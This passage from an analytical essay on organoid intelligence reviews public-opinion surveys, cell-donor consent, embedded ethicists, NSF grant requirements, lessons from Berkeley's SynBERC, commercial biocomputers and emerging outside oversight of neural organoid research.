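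In an experiment by Ota and colleagues, also in the review, 357 English speakers from the UK, the US and elsewhere judged scenarios about organoids that might feel pain or have visual experiences. Both possibilities affected their moral judgements, so Boyd's result does not mean that people think consciousness is morally unimportant. Someone can consistently want the research to continue and think it wrong to hurt an organoid that feels pain. It would therefore be a misuse of that result to tell a laboratory that it can worry less about consciousness because the people who believe in it are supportive.

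Boyd also found that even the strongest opponents became more supportive when the framing stressed medical benefits. Civic Science Fellows do not say whether the team assigned people to different framings at random. If it did, the framing caused the change. If it instead asked everyone about several uses, the result shows only that people prefer medical uses to others. Either way, we learn little about support for computing for its own sake.

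The same article describes the Pong-playing device as made from brain organoids, though the 2022 experiment used a flat layer of neurons. If the video made the same mistake, respondents were partly judging something the experiment had not shown.

Other studies differ on how much consciousness worries people. It was one of the main concerns for 28 patients and lay people in the Netherlands. Respondents to the Japanese survey of 326 people rated unanticipated risks, commercialisation and reproductive cloning as greater worries than consciousness. The organoid scientists whom Lavazza and Chinaia interviewed for *Human cerebral organoids* (2023) said that, in their experience, the public does not share ethicists' concern about it. That seems too strong, because Inarimori and colleagues count five studies in which lay participants did worry about consciousness. Overall, the studies suggest that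 many people care about it, but that it is seldom their only concern and often not the largest.

### What donors have agreed to

OI affects cell donors more directly than any other members of the public. Most stem-cell research relies on broad consent, in which a donor agrees in advance to a wide range of future uses, because asking every donor before every experiment is impractical.

MacDuffie and colleagues interviewed 11 adult donors and 56 parents of child donors in the US. Interviewees generally accepted broad consent for health research but wanted to hear how the work was going. Many parents thought researchers should ask for consent again once the child grew up.

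People are more reluctant when they know the cells may become brain tissue. Kataoka and colleagues (2025), in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, put this possibility to 326 people in Japan. About 36% rejected broad consent, 37% said it depended on the circumstances, and the remaining quarter or so accepted it or had no view. Those who refused wanted an explanation beforehand and a say over later uses, or did not trust researchers and institutions. The donation was hypothetical, and people who have actually given cells may be more willing.

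None of this establishes that donors would accept computing. A consent form that limits use to health research would not seem to cover a biocomputer built to save energy. One that allows any research might cover it, but the donor would probably not have had such a device in mind. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) notes that stored stem cells may be used in ways nobody could have foreseen at the time of donation, and says that donors need enough information to make an informed choice. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Henry Greely says that controversial areas need "something more than just a blanket consent". If four in ten people see an organoid as an extension of its donor, as Evans's survey suggests, using one for computing is more than a minor change of purpose.

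Commercial involvement may also affect public views. In focus groups, 19 Dutch patients with neurological disorders generally accepted that companies would be involved, but worried about excessive profits and losing control of their cells. OI would raise both worries if it led to a commercial computer.

Broad consent has two common alternatives. Under consent for governance, donors approve the rules and the body that will oversee later uses, instead of the uses themselves. Under dynamic consent, researchers keep donors informed about their work and let them opt in to new projects. Consent for governance may not satisfy people who want to know about each study, while dynamic consent takes time and money and suits donors who are comfortable online. Inarimori and colleagues favour a mixture, in which donors approve the oversight arrangements and receive short, plain briefings at important points.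 For OI, a plan to move a donor's cells from disease research to computing would be an obvious time to brief the donor, and probably to offer a fresh choice.

### Opinions and deliberation

The 2023 paper called for more than opinion research, because its three-way feedback loop was meant to let public views shape the next round of work. A survey can show how many people are uneasy, but not whether they would still be uneasy after questioning the researchers and hearing from people who disagree with them, or what change to an experiment would satisfy them.

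Three workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark are the closest thing to deliberation in the review. They had 19, 12 and 20 participants respectively, including patients, donors and members of civil society organisations. Participants supported organoid research if it came with oversight and proper consent, and raised concerns about commercialisation, access to any benefits and consciousness in brain organoids. The workshops dealt with organoids in general, and the review lists no citizens' panel or similar event on organoid computing.

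The Nuffield Council reports that the UK has had no public engagement on neural organoids, and doubts that findings from other countries will apply directly there. Its *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* ask research funders to prioritise such engagement. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) lists research on public attitudes and help with public dialogue among the tasks of a future international body. Experts are still recommending the public involvement that was proposed nearly four years ago as part of embedded ethics.

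There is a good case that the surveys so far are worth little, because they measure reactions to a paragraph or a video about something most people have never thought about. Between a fifth and a third of the Wisconsin respondents took neither side on most questions, and some gave answers that are hard to reconcile. About a quarter of participants in Ota's experiment failed the comprehension checks, and the team excluded them. Inarimori and colleagues conclude that answers depend heavily on framing.

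First reactions have consequences even when they are poorly informed, because people decide whether to donate cells, and politicians decide what to fund or ban, without first learning about organoids in a workshop. Greely similarly argues that worries about the misuse of donated cells deserve attention even if they prove unfounded. The political divide in the Wisconsin survey probably reflects general attitudes to science and religion more than settled opinions about organoids, but people would draw on those attitudes if organoids became a political issue.

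Both arguments seem right, and together they support using the surveys to anticipate where objections will come from, but not as permission to proceed. Researchers may instead use them to improve their publicity. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* recommends accurate communication to increase social acceptance, and Boyd's result about medical framing offers an easy way to raise support. Correcting a false belief about cloning is reasonable, but stressing medicine to people who object to computing would not answer their objection. A panel on organoid computing would need to consider medical and computing uses separately.

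## What happened when ethicists were embedded

Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, reports that an ethicist sits in on all of Thomas Hartung's laboratory meetings at Johns Hopkins, so that the team can discuss privacy or consciousness before either becomes a problem.

Lomax Boyd, who ran the survey on biocomputers, is the team's embedded ethicist. Boyd arrived on a Kavli Foundation fellowship and stayed at the Berman Institute as an assistant research professor. According to Civic Science Fellows, Boyd has about half a dozen grants, each covering 10 to 20% of a salary. Six grants at 10% would leave 40% of the salary unfunded. Boyd scrambles every few months to fill the gaps, and told them, "I don't honestly know how long I'll be able to do it."

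The research itself has more secure funding. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, awarded the team $15 million over five years, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Johns Hopkins awarded $15M to develop platform to study neurological diseases* (2026). Boyd is one of nine co-investigators. The money is for testing drugs and chemicals, not for computing. Researchers will measure how they affect learning and memory in organoids, including some grown from the cells of people with Alzheimer's disease.

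A separate grant of just under $2 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded the computing work since August 2025. NSF's summary, reproduced in HigherGov's *Bringing Reward to Embodied Organoid Intelligence*, describes assembloids (several organoids joined together) that would combine cortical tissue with tissue from two brain regions involved in reward. The team plans to use chemical reward signals to teach the assembloids simple video games and have them guide small robots. Bioethicists will "monitor every step", define measurable capacities such as sentience and agency, and apply "tiered safeguards" if there is evidence of consciousness.

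These promises go further than the ethics section of the 2023 paper. They also seem inconsistent with Hartung's remark to Spichak that the experiments are still "so far away" from being relevant material for ethicists. Hartung may well be right that today's organoids feel nothing. But if the capacity to suffer is what matters morally, circuits that mark outcomes as good or bad deserve ethicists' attention, preferably before anyone builds them.

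Civic Science Fellows, Johns Hopkins and Spichak give no example of an ethicist changing an experiment, protocol or public claim. The main product they describe is Boyd's research on public attitudes, and they don't report that the team revised any plan because of it.

This is only weak evidence that the arrangement has failed, because researchers would not normally announce that they had dropped an idea after a question in a laboratory meeting. But the accounts would look the same if the ethicists had no influence at all. The team could settle the matter with little effort by publishing a yearly log of what the ethicists recommended and what the researchers did about it.

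At least one public claim would have benefited from an ethicist's attention. In its summary of the 2025 grant, NSF raises the possibility of computers that use a million times less energy than today's AI systems. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* also cites Johns Hopkins research for energy savings of a million times or more. But the million-fold figure in the 2023 paper was for a whole human brain, not an organoid device.

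### What the National Science Foundation required

The 2022 workshop had recommended including ethicists in every OI grant or research team. NSF came close to making this a rule in November 2023, when it invited proposals for a programme called Biocomputing through EnGINeering Organoid Intelligence (BEGIN OI). Under NSF's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI-2024/25)* (2023), also known as solicitation 24-508, each team could receive up to $2 million over four years. Every proposal had to:

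- include research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), as one of three compulsory threads alongside computing theory and hardware;
- have expertise from the social, behavioural or economic sciences in the project's leadership;
- make ELSI scholars active collaborators who help to shape the research throughout the project;
- justify the choice of cell lines and explain how the team would reduce the risks of using them;
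- set measurable goals for all three threads.

NSF also refused to consider projects that used human embryonic stem cells or mixed human and animal tissue in one organism, a limit that no embedded ethicist could have imposed on a whole programme.

Civic Science Fellows later wrote that some NSF calls require all OI projects to have an ethicist as co-principal investigator (one of the people who jointly lead a grant). If they meant BEGIN OI, they overstated the requirement. NSF required an engineer among the principal investigators, but for the social sciences it asked only for "appropriate expertise" in the leadership, which a psychologist or an economist could supply.

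They also wrote that NSF judges ethics plans on an equal footing with scientific merit, which is partly right because applicants had to discuss ELSI in the intellectual merit part of the proposal. But reviewers' two main criteria were the usual ones, intellectual merit and benefit to society, and ELSI was one of eight additional criteria. NSF set no minimum budget for the ethics work and gave ELSI scholars no say over whether an experiment went ahead.

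The 2023 paper does not fully account for these conditions. Projects that NSF funded in 2022 under the same series of grants already combined engineering with ethical, legal and social research, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF invests in bio-inspired and bioengineered systems for artificial intelligence*.

### What the funded teams promised

In 2024 NSF awarded $14 million to seven projects, at Michigan, Notre Dame, Virginia Tech, Harvard, Maryland, UC Irvine and MIT. Some do not involve brain tissue. Notre Dame's uses heart muscle cells, and MIT's aims to make liver organoids that adapt to toxins and infections. Later recipients included Johns Hopkins, UC Santa Cruz, Boise State and Lehigh University, whose project is titled *Biocomputation of Dynamic Patterns with Cortical Neuronal Organoids*.

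The Boise State team wants to train organoids to control muscle contractions. Its ethics plan, described in Boise State University's *Researchers awarded $2 million grant to advance organoid intelligence research* (2025), covers the law on engineered tissue, rules for the laboratory, and the hopes and fears of people outside it. Don Winiecki, a professor of educational leadership who heads the ethics work, will consult scientists, lawyers, politicians, faith leaders, disability organisations and social media influencers. He will use what the university calls a Delphi study, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. This resembles the 2023 paper's feedback loop, although leaders and influencers are not a sample of the public. Winiecki has already said that the organoid "can't think", which is a surprising conclusion to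 reach at the start of a four-year ethics study.

The plan described in UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* (2025) is more technical. The team will develop benchmarks for organoid intelligence and use them partly to watch for signs of consciousness. It will also work on donor consent and the legal status of organoids. Henry Greely says the options for an organoid computer include treating it as a tissue sample, a laboratory animal or a person. Problem-solving benchmarks may be poor at detecting consciousness, for the same reason that the learning experiments provide little evidence about feeling. Students and members of the public will be able to run live experiments and discuss the ethics with the researchers. These discussions are likely to work better as education than as scrutiny because the researchers will lead them.

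Bioethicists at Michigan have been studying public acceptance and oversight since September 2024. According to NSF's summary in HigherGov's *Integrated human brain organoid systems for adaptive reservoir computing*, they will work with the engineers "at each step".

All these descriptions date from around the start of the grants, so they contain no ethics results and no examples of an ELSI scholar redirecting an experiment. The Johns Hopkins, Boise State and Lehigh grants run until summer 2029. NSF requires every team to write yearly reports and a final public report, which would be a natural place for such examples.

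### An earlier attempt at Berkeley

In 2006, NSF paid for a project similar to OI's embedded ethics at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led by the University of California, Berkeley. Winiecki nevertheless told Boise State that nobody had ever pursued ethics alongside a new science in this way. Synthetic biologists try to turn biology into an engineering discipline, and the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett were to find a better way for social scientists to work with them. In OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, their group promised to collaborate "from the outset" instead of studying the consequences afterwards. The OI founders made much the same promise 17 years later.

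Embedding went badly for Rabinow and Bennett, whose book about the experience Sharp draws on in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (2012). The scientists dismissed their concerns or showed little interest in them, and were sometimes openly hostile. Rabinow feared, for example, that someone could modify a virus and release it on an aeroplane. He eventually lost the leadership of the programme, which he and Bennett had named Human Practices, for reasons that Sharp calls largely unexplained.

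Balmer and Bulpin, reviewing Rabinow and Bennett's book *Designing Human Practices*, call the enterprise at least a partial failure. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to change how scientists worked, while others at the centre expected a conventional study of consequences. The two anthropologists blamed individual stubbornness, but also how the centre distributed its money and how NSF managed the funding. Bundschuh, in a German review, reports their conclusion that collaboration between such unequal partners will almost certainly fail without fundamental change. Only the social scientists had to learn the other group's discipline.

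This is mostly one side's account. Some synthetic biologists dismissed the book as undignified for making embarrassing private matters public. Balmer and Bulpin, who admire the ideas behind it, thought it uncharitable to other scholars.

Even so, SynBERC supports a common objection to embedded ethics, that the ethicists depend on the project they assess. The centre kept the programme. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* (Palmer and Endy, 2013) describes a "Practices Thrust" that helped to evaluate and guide best practices and policies. But an institution can keep its ethics post and replace an awkward ethicist, so the number of embedded ethicists is a poor measure of how freely they can speak.

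Defenders can reply that an outsider who depends on nobody in the laboratory also hears very little of what goes on there. Boyd's funding from several grants also offers some protection, because no single grant-holder can end the post. But the university's Applied Physics Laboratory helped to fund Boyd's survey, and one of its scientists co-leads the $15 million project. Rabinow also had a position in anthropology to fall back on when publishing a critical book, whereas someone who has to keep finding new grants to cover parts of a salary has more to lose.

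An endowed post, which Boyd would like universities to create, would remove much of this pressure, as would employment at a different institution. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, for example, collaborates with Feng Guo's organoid-computing laboratory at Indiana University but is employed elsewhere.

SynBERC also illustrates the objection that embedded ethicists cannot stop anything. Rabinow could warn about biological weapons but could not make the centre act. Universities and funders can already stop work, though, and giving the ethicist a veto might make matters worse, because researchers would have a reason to withhold half-formed ideas. Hearing those ideas early is the main advantage of embedding an ethicist.

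That reply is convincing only if the ethicist can go directly to someone with the power to intervene. The tiered safeguards at Johns Hopkins would be a good place to arrange this. The team could publish the findings that would trigger each tier and let the ethicist report them straight to the university or NSF. The grant summary doesn't specify any thresholds or who would apply the safeguards.

### Companies that sell biocomputers

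Grant conditions bind only grant recipients, and NSF accepted BEGIN OI proposals only from universities and non-profit organisations. The company Cortical Labs sells a biocomputer called the CL1. Customers can buy the hardware and grow their own cells, use the company's cells over the internet, or pay the company to run the whole experiment. The Swiss company FinalSpark has sold or given researchers remote access to its organoids since 2023, and has connected the organoids to a large language model that can run experiments for researchers. Spichak reports that both companies work with bioethicists, but doesn't say what those bioethicists can do if they object.

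Remote access also makes embedding harder. An ethicist at a company may know the company's own experiments well, but customers design theirs elsewhere. In early 2026, a graduate student at a hackathon programmed Cortical Labs' system to play the shooting game *DOOM*. Spichak cites this as an example of what people with little experience can build in seven to ten days.

Outside rules can still govern some of this work. University customers have their own review committees and must meet grant conditions, and companies could use their access agreements to limit what customers do. Journals could refuse papers that lack an ethics review. None of these measures would affect a company that experiments privately and does not publish.

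### The argument over the name

Some critics think the term "organoid intelligence" itself causes ethical problems. In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (2025), Michael Nestor of the company Autica Bio and Richard Wilson, a philosopher at Towson University, urge researchers to drop it. They argue that organoids lack the structure, long-range connections and exchange with the outside world that intelligence requires. They say that calling organised firing intelligent is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for putting something in the wrong logical class. They fear that exaggerated talk of sentience will lead to rules based on speculation and delay medical research.

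Several prominent neuroscientists are just as impatient. Sergiu Pașca, who makes organoids and assembloids at Stanford, told The New York Times that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He was complaining about start-ups such as Biological Black Box in Baltimore, which claims to be building "a new computing life form". Tony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks that organoids will never match silicon-based AI, because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks. In an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, the news outlet STAT reported that the field's founders do not welcome the investment in biocomputing.

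Supporters can say that the name describes an aim, and NSF asked applicants to define what they meant by "intelligence" and "learning". Hartung's own expectations are modest, since he thinks a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, which would limit its uses. The pole-balancing experiment, which came after Nestor and Wilson's article, also shows that organoids can adapt towards a goal, if only briefly.

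The critics still have the stronger argument about the name. "Intelligence" is as easy to misread as "sentience" was in the Pong paper. Their argument against regulation is weaker, because renaming the field would not change what researchers build. Pașca dislikes the term but still thinks the field needs oversight.

### Oversight from outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Pașca and Greely brought 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The Asilomar Conference published its report in September 2026.

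Participants complained that university committees review one protocol at a time and that nobody knows how much organoid research is under way. The international guidelines for stem-cell research require scientists to report work on organoids in a dish, but not to submit it for review, however complex the organoid. Greely told Stanford Law School that an assembloid of 20 organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain. The US regulates research that causes pain to mice, but Greely said of organoids that "there's nobody to regulate them".

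The Asilomar Conference report calls for continuous monitoring of the field. Some participants also proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a compulsory ethical review. One working group wanted a permanent advice service for local committees. But the groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules, and they did not agree on which organisation should provide it. The next phase would take two to three years and produce draft guidelines and a monitoring system.

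The Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced a narrower UK effort on 29 October 2026 in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*. The alliance includes the bodies that oversee human tissue, health research and animal experiments. It will write best-practice guidance, which is likely to cover consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for organoids, and will consider organoids joined to computers. The guidance will not be law, but some members already have legal powers and could draw on it when they use them.

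Bodies like these can compare laboratories, set one threshold for all of them, and address companies as well as universities. They do not depend on the goodwill of one laboratory head, although Pașca's role at Asilomar shows that they may not be independent of the profession. With an agreed definition of "sentience", teams would also not each have to invent their own.

Outside monitors will usually learn about an experiment late. The ethicist at Johns Hopkins can question a reward circuit at the meeting where someone first suggests it, while an outside monitor might first read about it in a published paper. A threshold for compulsory review will also work only if someone notices that a laboratory is close to crossing it. An embedded ethicist is well placed to notice this, but needs someone outside the laboratory to report it to.
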